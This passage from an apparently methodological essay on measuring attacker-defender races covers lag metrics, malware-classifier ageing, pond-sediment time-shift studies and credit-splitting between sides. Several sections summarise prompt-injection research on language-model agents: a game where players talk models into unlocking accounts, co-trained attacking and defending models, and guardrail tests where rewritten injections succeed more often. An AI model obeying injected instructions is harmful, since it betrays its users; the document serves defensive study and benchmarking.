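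Where no experiment is possible, a comparison group helps. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed an online game in which players protect an account with instructions to a language model and try to talk their way into other players' accounts. Among break-ins whose victim returned to the game within a week, 78% were followed by a changed defence in that week. This looks like strong evidence that break-ins trigger new defences. But players also change their defences after attacks that fail. Compared with a failed attack on the same player, a break-in raised the chance of a change within a day by only 3.3 percentage points. Over all break-ins, including those whose victims stayed away, 17% were followed by a change within a day, so many of these changes might have happened anyway. (A failed attack may itself prompt a change, so the 3.3 points measure the effect of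 losing, not of being attacked.)

The new defences worked against the attacks that preceded them. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate of closely related attacks fell by 24.5 points more against the player who had changed defences than against other players over the same period. Triggering time relies on this kind of match, but here the evidence that the break-in prompted the change is weak.

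When a single dated event has no comparison group, researchers can compare what followed with what earlier trends predict. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) did this for an international takedown of services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. It modelled weekly attack counts, allowing for trend and season. One type of attack fell from around 300,000 to 240,000, but the decline was not statistically significant. The method involves some judgement, because the researchers set the start and end of each effect partly by looking at the data.

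### Days, working hours and computation

All these times are in calendar days, which show a defender how long users stay protected but are a poor measure of the attacker's effort. According to BleepingComputer, the developers of the Rhadamanthys malware said that reversing Chrome's new encryption took them 10 minutes. They were boasting about a product they sell, and the figure presumably leaves out testing and distribution. Still, it suggests that much of the six weeks before Lumma's update was not spent on the technical problem. An attacker who needs six weeks of work to respond to each new defense is in a very different position from one who needs 10 minutes but was busy with other things.

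Working hours can also explain delays that look random. The firewall blocked the first six batches of bridges on weekdays between 10:00 and 17:00 Chinese time, so Fifield and colleagues suspected that a person had to do some step by hand. If so, a bridge released on a Friday evening would gain more than two days before being blocked, even if the censor worked at its usual speed.

For automated opponents, the natural unit of time is a round or an amount of computation. In the Core War experiments of Kumar and colleagues, a generation is one round of optimisation, however long it takes to run. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports 576 rounds between AI agents that attack and repair software. The attacking agent sees the defender's latest repair, so the experimenters don't have to infer what it is responding to. In one round they examined closely,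 a repair stopped the original attack, the attacking agent read the repair, and a later attack succeeded.

In such experiments, researchers often choose the generation times. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a training experiment with an attacking and a defending language model, in which the defender gets one update for every two rounds of attacker training. The attacker's generation time is therefore half the defender's by design, and the paper warns that its conclusions may not hold for stronger or more frequent defender updates. Generation time can also fall in calendar time while staying the same in computation. If a new generation takes 1,000 processor-hours, a side that buys enough hardware to go from 10 processors to 100 cuts its generation time from 100 hours to 10, but each generation still uses the same amount of computation.

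## Measuring lag behind the opponent

Lag, the last of the framework's four timing metrics, is the age an attack must reach before current defences handle it acceptably, whether or not either side was responding to the other. A spam filter that stops last month's scams but misses this week's has a lag of between a week and a month. The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as acceptable.

### Looking back and looking ahead

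The analyst chooses $\varepsilon$, the lowest acceptable effectiveness, and pairs the defence in force at each time $t$ with the attack in use $\lambda$ time units earlier. Mireles and colleagues define the defender's lag (LBT, for "lagging-behind time") as the smallest $\lambda$ for which every such pairing is acceptable:

$$LBT(D) = \min\{\lambda \ge 0 : D_t(A_{t-\lambda}) \ge \varepsilon \text{ for all } \lambda \le t \le T\}$$

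A lag of 0 means that the defender always keeps pace. This version is strict, because one poor result at any time rules out that value of $\lambda$. A looser version requires only an acceptable average:

$$\frac{1}{T-\lambda+1}\sum_{t=\lambda}^{T} D_t(A_{t-\lambda}) \ge \varepsilon$$

The attacker's lag looks forward. It pairs each defence with the attack in use $\lambda$ units later and takes the largest $\lambda$ that passes:

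$$LBT(A) = \max\{\lambda \ge 0 : D_t(A_{t+\lambda}) \ge \varepsilon \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T-\lambda\}$$

The attacker's lag is how far into the future today's defences would still work. If the lag is three months, today's defences would still work against the attacks made three months from now.

The 2019 paper assigns a lag of $-\infty$ to a defender who never catches up. Software that ranks defenders from shortest lag to longest would put that defender first, so $+\infty$ is the safer choice.

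### Lag in the worked example

For $\lambda = 1$, the six pairings in the example run from $D_0$ against $A_0$ at $t = 1$ to $D_4$ against $A_4$ at $t = 6$, and score 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70. The same procedure for every age gives:

| Age of attack, $\lambda$ | Pairings | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.593 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.690 |
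| 3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

To find the strict lag, one reads down the "lowest" column to the first value that reaches $\varepsilon$. For the averaged lag, one does the same in the last column. The attacker's values come from a similar table of forward pairings, with the averaging rule extended to the attacker:

| $\varepsilon$ | Defender, strict | Defender, averaged | Attacker, strict | Attacker, averaged |
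|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | none | 3 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | none | none |
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | none | none |

At $\varepsilon = 0.60$ the defender's strict lag is 4 and the averaged lag is 1. At 0.55 they are 1 and 0. Lowering the threshold by 0.05 therefore cuts the strict lag by three time steps out of a possible six, and a defender who wanted to look good could truthfully report the averaged lag of 0. A lag means little without its threshold and version. For example, the lag of 1.14 years that Mireles and colleagues report for Snort is an average for a threshold of only 12% detection.

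The paper uses $>$ in one formula for the defender's lag and $\ge$ in the next, and the choice affects the result here. With $>$, the strict lag at 0.55 would be 4 instead of 1, because the lowest score for ages 1 to 3 is exactly 0.55.

All of this sensitivity comes from $D_3$, which was in force for one time step and scored 0.55. If the defender had kept $D_0$ for that step, the strict lag at 0.60 would have been 1. The strict version suits a defender, such as a bank, for whom one bad day is a disaster, but it can't distinguish a brief lapse from a permanent weakness.

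Long lags also rest on little evidence, since the number of pairings shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The three pairings behind the strict lag of 4 are all $D_4$ against $A_0$. The attacker's averaged lag of 5 at $\varepsilon = 0.40$ is based on the mean of just two scores, 0.65 and 0.30, and the second is below the threshold.

### Reviving old opponents

Biologists can measure lag in organisms that survive long storage. In a time-shift experiment, they test organisms from one point in time against opponents from their past, present and future. Tests between contemporaries alone can give constant results even while both sides change, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains.

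Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues studied this lag using organisms from the mud of a Belgian pond (*Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, 2007). The water flea *Daphnia magna* lives there with a bacterium, *Pasteuria ramosa*, that infects and castrates it, and both leave dormant stages in the sediment. The researchers cut two sediment cores into 2-centimetre layers, each covering two to four years. They hatched fleas from each layer and exposed them to bacteria from the layer below (the past), the same layer, and the layer above (the future).

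On average, past bacteria infected 55% of the fleas, contemporary bacteria 65% and future bacteria 57%. Contemporary bacteria did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested, and better than future ones at 11. The bacteria had adapted to the fleas of their own time and lost this advantage within a few years.

Decaestecker and colleagues found a significant effect of the time shift in the first core, where they had three samples of bacteria per layer, but no significant overall effect in the second, where they had one. They suspect that this is because samples from the same layer vary a lot. Someone who tests a filter against a single saved attack per month could miss an effect for the same reason.

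Subtracting the infection rates from 1 gives the fleas' effectiveness as defenders: 0.45 against past bacteria, 0.35 against contemporary ones and 0.43 against future ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.40$, the fleas' averaged lag is one layer, or two to four years. But the fleas are also acceptably effective against bacteria from one layer ahead, so the bacteria's averaged lag is one layer too, and each side appears to lag behind the other. The formulas allow this because they require only one acceptable value of $\lambda$, regardless of the values in between. They work as intended only if newer attacks are harder to stop than older ones.

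Human immune systems provide another exception. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who caught hepatitis C in 1977. Blood from 1990 contained no antibodies that could neutralise either the 1977 strain or the 1990 strain. Blood taken a year later neutralised the 1990 strain but still not the 1977 one. The formula might put the patient's lag at about a year, even though the much older 1977 strain would still have escaped the antibodies. An analyst should therefore test the defence against attacks of every age above the reported lag, particularly if it drops old rules.

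### Escalation or cycling

Gandon and colleagues use the shape of the time-shift curve to distinguish two kinds of race. In escalation, both sides keep accumulating improvements, so parasites from further in the future are always more infective and the curve rises. In cycling, types of host and parasite become common, lose their advantage and later return, so the curve goes up and down. Laboratory experiments with bacteria and the viruses that infect them (phages) produced a rising curve. The pond results don't fit escalation because their curve peaks in the middle.

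Short time shifts can't distinguish the two, because a cycle also rises for part of its length. The simplest model that Gandon and colleagues give for cycling shows why. It has one gene with two variants on each side, and their frequencies follow sine waves of period $T$, with the parasite's wave $L$ time units behind the host's. If each sample comes from a single moment, the average infectivity of parasites from $D$ time units after the host is

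$$W(D) = \tfrac{1}{2} + a\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(L - D)}{T}\right),$$

where $a$ depends on how widely the frequencies swing. Infectivity peaks at $D = L$, so the position of the peak is the parasite's lag. A parasite that is one year behind does best against hosts from a year before its own time.

Suppose that the cycle lasts eight years, the parasite lags by one year and $a$ is 0.09. Three researchers who choose different gaps between their samples would find:

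| Gap between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary | Future parasites | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Escalation |
| 4 years | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Parasites adapted to the present |
| 8 years | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | No change |

All three would be studying the same cycle. To tell it from escalation, they would need several gaps, some of them long.

The model also gives an upper limit on the lag in the pond. Contemporary parasites can do better than both past and future ones only if $2L < D < T - 2L$. The layers are two to four years apart, so the bacteria would have been less than one or two years behind the fleas. Gandon and colleagues likewise conclude that the parasite tracks its host very closely, and suggest that it faces stronger selection or has more genetic variation.

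Pooling samples from different times makes lag harder to measure. A single layer of mud may hold 10 to 20 generations of fleas. In simulations by Decaestecker and colleagues, bacteria from the near future were the most infective when each sample covered one generation, but contemporary bacteria were the most infective when each covered eleven. They attribute the difference to averaging. Gandon and colleagues reply that averaging only flattens the curve of infectivity over time. They suspect that the curve changed shape because the thicker layers in the simulations were also further apart. If a security analyst pools scores by quarter, the averaging may therefore hide a cycle, and comparing quarters that are too far apart may misrepresent it.

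Whether the parasite appears to be gaining on its host also depends on the outcome measured. Over the decades that the cores covered, the bacteria's ability to infect contemporary fleas showed no net change. But the bacteria produced more and more spores in the fleas they infected, and reduced the fleas' fertility further.

A rising curve doesn't prove that two sides are responding to each other, since both may be adapting to their surroundings. *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* describes time-shift tests on two soil bacteria that address this problem by including lines of each species grown alone for the same period. Security has no easy equivalent, because researchers can't isolate malware authors from antivirus software for years.

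### Malware classifiers that age

Researchers can run a forward-looking test on a large scale with machine-learning malware detectors. They train a classifier on programs from one period, freeze it, and score it on programs from later periods. The scores fill in one row of the grid and show how long the classifier stays effective as programs change.

Many early studies ignored time order. They shuffled programs from all years together, trained classifiers on most of them and tested on the rest. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the results, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It scored classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On shuffled data, two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83. When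 they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

Shuffling helps because malware comes in families of close variants. A random split almost always puts some members of each family in the training set, but a detector in real use regularly encounters families that appeared after its training.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, since otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at 10% for Android. This last condition can matter as much as the first. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.94 and 0.96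 even though the training apps were older than the test apps.

To summarise the ageing of a classifier in one number, they introduced the area under time (AUT). If $f_k$ is the score in the $k$-th of $N$ test periods, then

$$AUT = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1 + f_N}{2} + f_2 + f_3 + \dots + f_{N-1}\right).$$

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the curve that joins a classifier's monthly scores, and a classifier that stayed perfect would get 1. Over the 24 test months, Drebin got 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network 0.64. Those scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

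AUT is a score rather than a length of time, and it can't replace lag. In the worked example, $D_0$ scores 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.30 against the attacks from $t = 1$ to $t = 6$, which gives an AUT of 0.59. A defence that scored 0.59 at every step would have the same AUT. With $\varepsilon = 0.60$, however, $D_0$ is acceptable for the first five steps and unacceptable at the sixth, while the constant defence is unacceptable from the start.

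AUT also varies with the starting year. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested each on the year after. On one of their two datasets, three of the five scored as follows:

| Classifier | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
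| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

A study that tested only on 2018 would have ranked MalScan first, although it was the worst of the three in every other year. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several starting years. Strict and averaged lag also differ here. If the acceptable score is 0.70, Drebin's average score one year ahead is high enough, but it fails the strict test because its 2017 score is too low.

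The data source can matter more than the year. Drebin's mean was 0.88 on the other dataset, which covers the same years and also meets the three conditions. Chow and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to how the datasets' makers chose app stores and how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware.

The longest recent record comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, who assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four standard classifiers on 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best of the four on the earliest test data, LightGBM, gave these average results:

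| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, months left out of training | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The classifier went from missing almost no malware to missing half of it within about three years, and its miss rate rose comparatively little over the next eight. The source archive had no usable apps from 2015, so the results don't show how quickly the decline began. F1 also varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 to 28 points in both later periods.

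The starting score is probably too high. The test months were the last of each year, so the apps from December 2013 are older than half of the training data. Haque and colleagues also aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. At a malware share of 10%, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.88. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on this balance, so it is the better guide to ageing.

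Attackers cause only part of the decline. Haque and colleagues also list changes in Android itself and in the habits of ordinary developers among the causes, so a frozen classifier might lose accuracy even if malware authors ignored it.

In practice, companies retrain their detectors, which helps but doesn't stop the ageing. The extended version of the earlier study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even regularly retrained classifiers may perform unevenly over time. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) compared ways of retraining and tracked the stability of the link between a program's features and whether it was malware. When that link weakened, F1 often fell too, and both tended to recover with more effective retraining, though the two did not always change together.

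### How old is an attack?

Every measure of lag depends on knowing when an attack first appeared, which is hard to establish for malware. Attackers can easily alter the creation date inside an Android app, and old malware keeps circulating for years. Missing a ten-year-old app that was recently re-uploaded counts as a failure against an old attack if the app is dated by its creation, but against a new one if it is dated by its latest upload. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date of publication in an app store for tests meant to represent that store.

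Windows programs have the same problem. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the compilation date stored in each of 2.9 million files with the date when someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The dates often disagreed for both harmless and malicious files, so a false date alone doesn't indicate an attacker. Some ordinary build tools replace the compilation date so that the same code always produces an identical file.

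The submission date is more reliable, but it shows only that a file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which other antivirus companies sometimes saw a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. Such delays make attacks look newer than they are, and so make defenders look faster. If a defence needs 130 days to catch up with a new attack, and VirusTotal receives the attack 100 days late, the measured lag is 30 days. Machine learning can't yet correct these delays. Raff and Kapoor trained several kinds of model to estimate submission dates from the files themselves, and none could put the files in a useful order.

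## Measuring the impact of each new strategy

A defender can respond to every attack within a week and still gain almost nothing from each response, so the 2019 framework has three metrics for the size of an effect. Evolutionary effectiveness averages one side's results against a single opposing generation. Relative generational impact is the change in the live score from one time step to the next. Aggregated generational impact is meant to combine those changes into one figure for the whole period, but its formula is faulty.

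### Average effectiveness against one opponent

To find the defender's evolutionary effectiveness (EE) against an attack, one scores the defence in force at every time step against that attack and averages the results. Mireles and colleagues define it as

$$EE(D,j) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} D_t(A_{t'_j}).$$

In the worked example, $D_0$ was in force for three steps, $D_3$ for one and $D_4$ for three. The average against $A_0$ is therefore $(3 \times 0.60 + 0.55 + 3 \times 0.80)/7 = 0.679$.

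| Attack | Average over all steps | Average since the attack appeared |
|---|---|---|
| $A_0$ | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| $A_4$ | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| $A_6$ | 0.350 | 0.400 |

The last column is a variant that Mireles and colleagues also suggest. It leaves out defences that the defender had already replaced when the attack appeared, so it covers all three defences for $A_0$ but only the best one for $A_6$. The variant is closer to what happened, but the full average is better for comparing attacks because it covers the same defences for every attack.

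The attacker's version holds one defence fixed and averages over the attacks in use at each step. It gives 0.571 for $D_0$, 0.507 for $D_3$ and 0.714 for $D_4$. These are still defence scores, so lower values are better for the attacker.

A defender's score against its training partner may rise only because the partner has stopped improving. A fixed opponent is a useful reference because it can't get weaker. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending language models against each other, measures progress against past opponents and an outside attacker.

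### The change at each step

Relative generational impact (RGI) compares the live score with the one before:

$$RGI(t) = D_t(A_t) - D_{t-1}(A_{t-1}).$$

| $t$ | Live pairing | Score | RGI | Who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $D_0$ against $A_0$ | 0.60 | – | – |
| 1 | $D_0$ against $A_0$ | 0.60 | 0 | nobody |
| 2 | $D_0$ against $A_0$ | 0.60 | 0 | nobody |
| 3 | $D_3$ against $A_0$ | 0.55 | −0.05 | defender |
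| 4 | $D_4$ against $A_4$ | 0.70 | +0.15 | both |
| 5 | $D_4$ against $A_4$ | 0.70 | 0 | nobody |
| 6 | $D_4$ against $A_6$ | 0.40 | −0.30 | attacker |

The value can be negative even when the attacker does nothing. At $t = 3$, it was negative because the defender installed a worse defence, although Mireles and colleagues read a negative value as the attacker outmanoeuvring the defender. A value of 0 can result from two large changes that cancel out, as at mail service B in the invented spam example.

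RGI also misses improvements against strategies that have not yet appeared. $D_4$ raised the score against $A_6$ from 0.35 to 0.40, but two steps before $A_6$ appeared. When $A_6$ arrives, RGI records only a loss, although the score would have fallen to 0.35 without $D_4$.

### Adding up the changes

Aggregated generational impact (AGI) should show how much the defender gained over the whole period. Mireles and colleagues plot the live scores, join them with straight lines, and treat each rise or fall as a triangle one time step wide. The area of each triangle is half its height, and AGI is the sum of the areas divided by $T$. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the RGI at step $i$, the preprint of their paper gives the area as

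$$G(i) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i > 0\\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i < 0\\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

If the score falls, $\Delta_i$ is negative and the minus sign makes it positive, so the formula counts the defender's losses as gains. In the worked example, it gives $(0.025 + 0.075 + 0.150)/6 = +0.042$, although the defender's score fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The paper's version for smooth curves has the same problem.

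This looks like a slip, because the paper also sets the attacker's AGI equal to minus the defender's. Under the printed formula, no attacker could have a positive value. The formula instead measures how much the score moved, in either direction. Anyone using the later journal version should check its signs first.

Removing the minus sign fixes the direction but exposes another problem. All the scores between the first and the last cancel:

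$$AGI(D) = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Delta_i = \frac{D_T(A_T) - D_0(A_0)}{2T} = \frac{0.40 - 0.60}{12} = -0.017.$$

A defence that failed completely from $t = 1$ to $t = 5$ and then recovered to 0.40 would also get −0.017.

The result also shrinks as the period grows. If nothing changed after $t = 6$ and the record ran to $t = 60$, AGI would be −0.0017, a tenth of its earlier size, even though the defender would be no better off. Even a rise from 0 to 1 over 1,000 daily steps would give an AGI of only 0.05%. The 0.01% that Mireles and colleagues report for Snort is best read against that figure.

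They prefer triangles to a plain sum partly because areas also work when the time intervals differ in length. But the area depends on how often they measure the score. Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 0.70 to 0.40 over two steps. Measuring only at the two ends gives one triangle with an area of 0.30. An extra measurement halfway, at 0.55, gives two triangles with a total area of 0.15, so the loss appears to halve even though the defence performed the same.

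It is simpler to report the total change, −0.20 in the worked example, next to the average live score. The area-under-time formula for ageing classifiers gives an average of 0.608. This is slightly above the starting score of 0.60 because the high scores at $t = 4$ and $t = 5$ outweigh the low one at the end.

An average doesn't show the order of events, so it helps to calculate it over shorter windows as well. The extended version of *TESSERACT* does this for two malware classifiers trained on apps from 2014. Over four years, Drebin averaged 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49, but DeepDrebin was ahead in the second year, by 0.55 to 0.51, and behind in the third, by 0.35 to 0.39.

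### Dividing the credit when both sides change

At $t = 4$ the live score rose by 0.15, but the defender and the attacker had both changed. The 2019 framework has no metric for dividing such a change between them. The grid contains the necessary scores, however, if one imagines the two changes happening one after the other:

| Order | Effect of the new defence | Effect of the new attack | Total |
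|---|---|---|---|
| Defence changes first | 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25 | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Attack changes first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Average | +0.225 | −0.075 | +0.15 |

The two orders give different results because $D_4$ improves on $D_3$ by 0.25 against the old attack but by only 0.20 against the new one. The 0.05 difference comes from the combination of new defence and new attack, and averaging the two orders assigns half of it to each side.

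Economists have the same problem when several causes act on one outcome. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. The method comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. It is the only rule whose shares add up to the total, don't depend on the order, give nothing to a factor that never has an effect, and scale with the outcome. Demographers similarly divide the difference between two death rates into a part due to the populations' ages and a part due to the death rates at each age. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* includes no separate term for the interaction between the two, to make the results easier to interpret.

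Over the whole worked example, the defender's changes contributed −0.05 at $t = 3$ and +0.225 at $t = 4$, for a total of +0.175. The attacker's changes contributed −0.075 and −0.30, for a total of −0.375. These totals add up to the −0.20. The defender's updates helped overall, but the attacker's changes hurt about twice as much.

These totals depend on which intermediate generations are included. If we compare only the first pair ($D_0$ and $A_0$) with the last ($D_4$ and $A_6$), the same method gives the defender +0.15 and the attacker −0.35. Similarly, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that estimates of progress in AI algorithms depend strongly on the reference point.

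The average can also be the wrong choice when the order of the changes is known. At mail service B, whose catch rate was 90% in both January and June, the filter update is worth +0.05 if counted before the spammers' change and +0.40 if counted after it, for an average of +0.225. But B's updates came after the spammers had found new methods, so the actual order gives +0.40 to the filter and −0.40 to the spammers. Averaging makes sense when the two changes fall in the same time step and nobody knows which came first. Even then, an analyst should report the results for both orders, because a wide gap between them means that one can't determine from the data how much each change affected the catch rate.

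Researchers who control both sides can try to separate them by freezing one. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, trained an AI agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, while an automated attacker searched for instructions that still worked. They then repeated the process with one side held fixed:

| Which side changed | Attack success at start | Attack success at end | Change in defence effectiveness |
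|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.294 | 0.032 | +0.262 |
| Defender only | 0.404 | 0.000 | +0.404 |
| Attacker only | 0.273 | 0.662 | −0.389 |

The defender gained 0.262 when both sides changed, but would have gained only 0.015 if the separate effects had simply added up. One reason for the gap is that the runs had different starting points, and the frozen attacker used a standard set of attacks instead of newly found ones. A larger reason is that each side learns from its opponent, so training against a fixed set of attacks produces a different defender than training against a changing set. Freezing one side shows what the other can achieve alone. To divide the 0.262 into separate effects, one would have to save the attacker and the defender from every round and test every saved attacker against every saved defender, as in the grid.

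### False alarms, lost usefulness and cost

The faults of the outcome measure carry over to all three metrics. A detection rate does not reflect the benefit of deleting rules to reduce false alarms, as with SpamAssassin's 2004 release. Mireles and colleagues give such deletions as one reason newer versions of Snort sometimes detect less of a given attack.

A detection rate also ignores extra false alarms, as with Snort's 2020 rules, and the extended version of *TESSERACT* shows how large this effect can be. It trained Drebin once with about 10% malware in the training data, the realistic share, and once with 95%, to make it catch as much as possible:

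| Four-year results | 10% malware in training | 95% malware in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of malware caught | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Average F1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Malicious apps missed | 13,251 | 5,878 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 3,201 | 48,891 |

The change raised the share of malware caught by 0.36 but lowered F1, which also accounts for false alarms, by 0.13. Neither figure is enough to decide whether the change was worthwhile. The second classifier missed 7,373 fewer malicious apps but wrongly flagged 45,690 more harmless ones, or about 6.2 extra false alarms for each extra detection. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a malicious app is more than 6.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. A bank might choose it, but an app store that checks every alarm by hand might not.

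With AI agents, a defence can succeed by preventing the agent from doing its job. Yang and colleagues tested a guardrail called TSGuard on an agent built on the model Llama-3.1-8B. It reduced the attack success rate from 18.9% to 3.4%. But the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack, without also obeying the attacker, fell from 67.9% to zero. The impact of installing TSGuard is +0.155 by one measure and −0.679 by the other. (Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, although they also list results for TSGuard that are less extreme.)

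One remedy is to report how much each side loses to the other. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes an upper limit for each side. The attacker's limit is its success rate against a model with no defence, and the defender's is the accuracy of the model's refusals when the user is not an attacker. The attacker's shortfall from its limit measures how much the guardrail reduces its success, and the defender's shortfall measures how much usability it loses because of the attacker. A success rate still doesn't capture the effect of a defence that only makes attacks slower or more expensive.

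### Differences, ratios and log-odds

Scores near 0 or 1 leave little room for further change. Yang and colleagues tested two defences against 48 attacks, of which 3 succeeded against Meta-SecAlign and 4 against TSGuard. When the researchers rewrote the same attacks to make them less conspicuous, 10 succeeded against Meta-SecAlign and 26 against TSGuard. The original attacks succeeded too rarely to reveal this difference.

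Harder tests are the best solution, but the scale used to compare scores also matters. RGI uses plain differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.59 counts the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.99. The first rise reduces the share of attacks that get through from 50% to 41%, while the second reduces it from 10% to 1%, so users receive a tenth as many. Dividing the new miss rate by the old one shows this difference. Another option is the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

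| Change in effectiveness | Difference | Misses after ÷ misses before | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | +0.09 | 0.91 | +2.40 |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | +0.09 | 0.82 | +0.36 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | +0.09 | 0.10 | +2.40 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | +0.0009 | 0.10 | +2.30 |

A ratio of misses works well for a defence that already stops nearly everything, such as a commercial spam filter, but poorly for one that stops very little. If a detector goes from catching 1% of attacks to catching 10%, its catch rate rises tenfold, but its misses fall by only 9%. Log-odds show a large change at both ends of the scale. Swapping the defender's success rate for the attacker's only reverses their sign, so the measure works the same way for both sides.

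When every successful attack does about the same damage, differences in rates measure harm better than log-odds do. Suppose an update lowers a filter's catch rate for one kind of spam from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises it for another from 0.99 to 0.999. In log-odds the changes are −0.20 and +2.31, so on average the update looks like a large improvement. But if 1,000 messages of each kind arrive, the filter stops 50 fewer of the first and only 9 more of the second, so users receive 41 more spam messages.

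The choice of scale may make little difference to how credit is divided. At $t = 4$ in the worked example, the attacker's contribution is 33% as large as the defender's in plain differences and 36% as large in log-odds. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values to divide improvements in image recognition between better algorithms, more computing power and more data, and its results also held up in log-odds. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the same method in plain units only. The two scales could disagree more when scores are closer to 0 or 1, so it is worth calculating the split on both.

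Log-odds also become infinite for success rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are common in small tests. A standard correction adds half a success and half a failure to the counts. With this correction, a defence that stops all of 50 attacks has log-odds of 4.6, and one that stops all of 500 has 6.9. The difference between two perfect scores reflects only the number of attacks in each test.

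## A full measurement on real traffic

Only one published study appears to have applied the 2019 framework to real traffic. Mireles and colleagues tested the intrusion detection system Snort by replaying recorded attacks against 18 releases from a 1,294-day period beginning in December 2012. They measured the true-positive rate, the share of malicious traffic that sets off an alert.

The first set of recordings came from honeypots (decoy computers) at about 7,000 internet addresses, from February 2013 to December 2015. The honeypots only partly imitated services such as file sharing, web pages and databases, so they recorded little of what an attacker would do after the first contact. The second set came from the DEF CON hacking contests of 2013, 2014 and 2015. The researchers picked one of 20 teams at random and used its traffic from one day of each contest.

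| | Honeypots | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generations | one per day (assumed) | one per year |
| Average same-day detection | 8.11% | 17.67% |
| Effective generation time | 3 times generation time | 49, 441 and 69 days |
| Aggregated generational impact | 0.01% | – |
| Lag | – | 1.14 years, at a threshold of 12% |

The researchers treated all of this traffic as malicious, so the study can't measure false alarms. If some of the contest traffic was harmless, the true detection rate was higher than 17.67%.

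### Releases and honeypot attacks

If one release in three improved detection of a given day's attacks, the effective generation time would be roughly three times the generation time. Mireles and colleagues give one of the waits as 208 days. But a Snort release came out on day 208 of the study, and the honeypot recordings begin on day 80, so 208 is probably the day of that release, not the length of the wait. Counted from the first recorded attack, the wait was 128 days.

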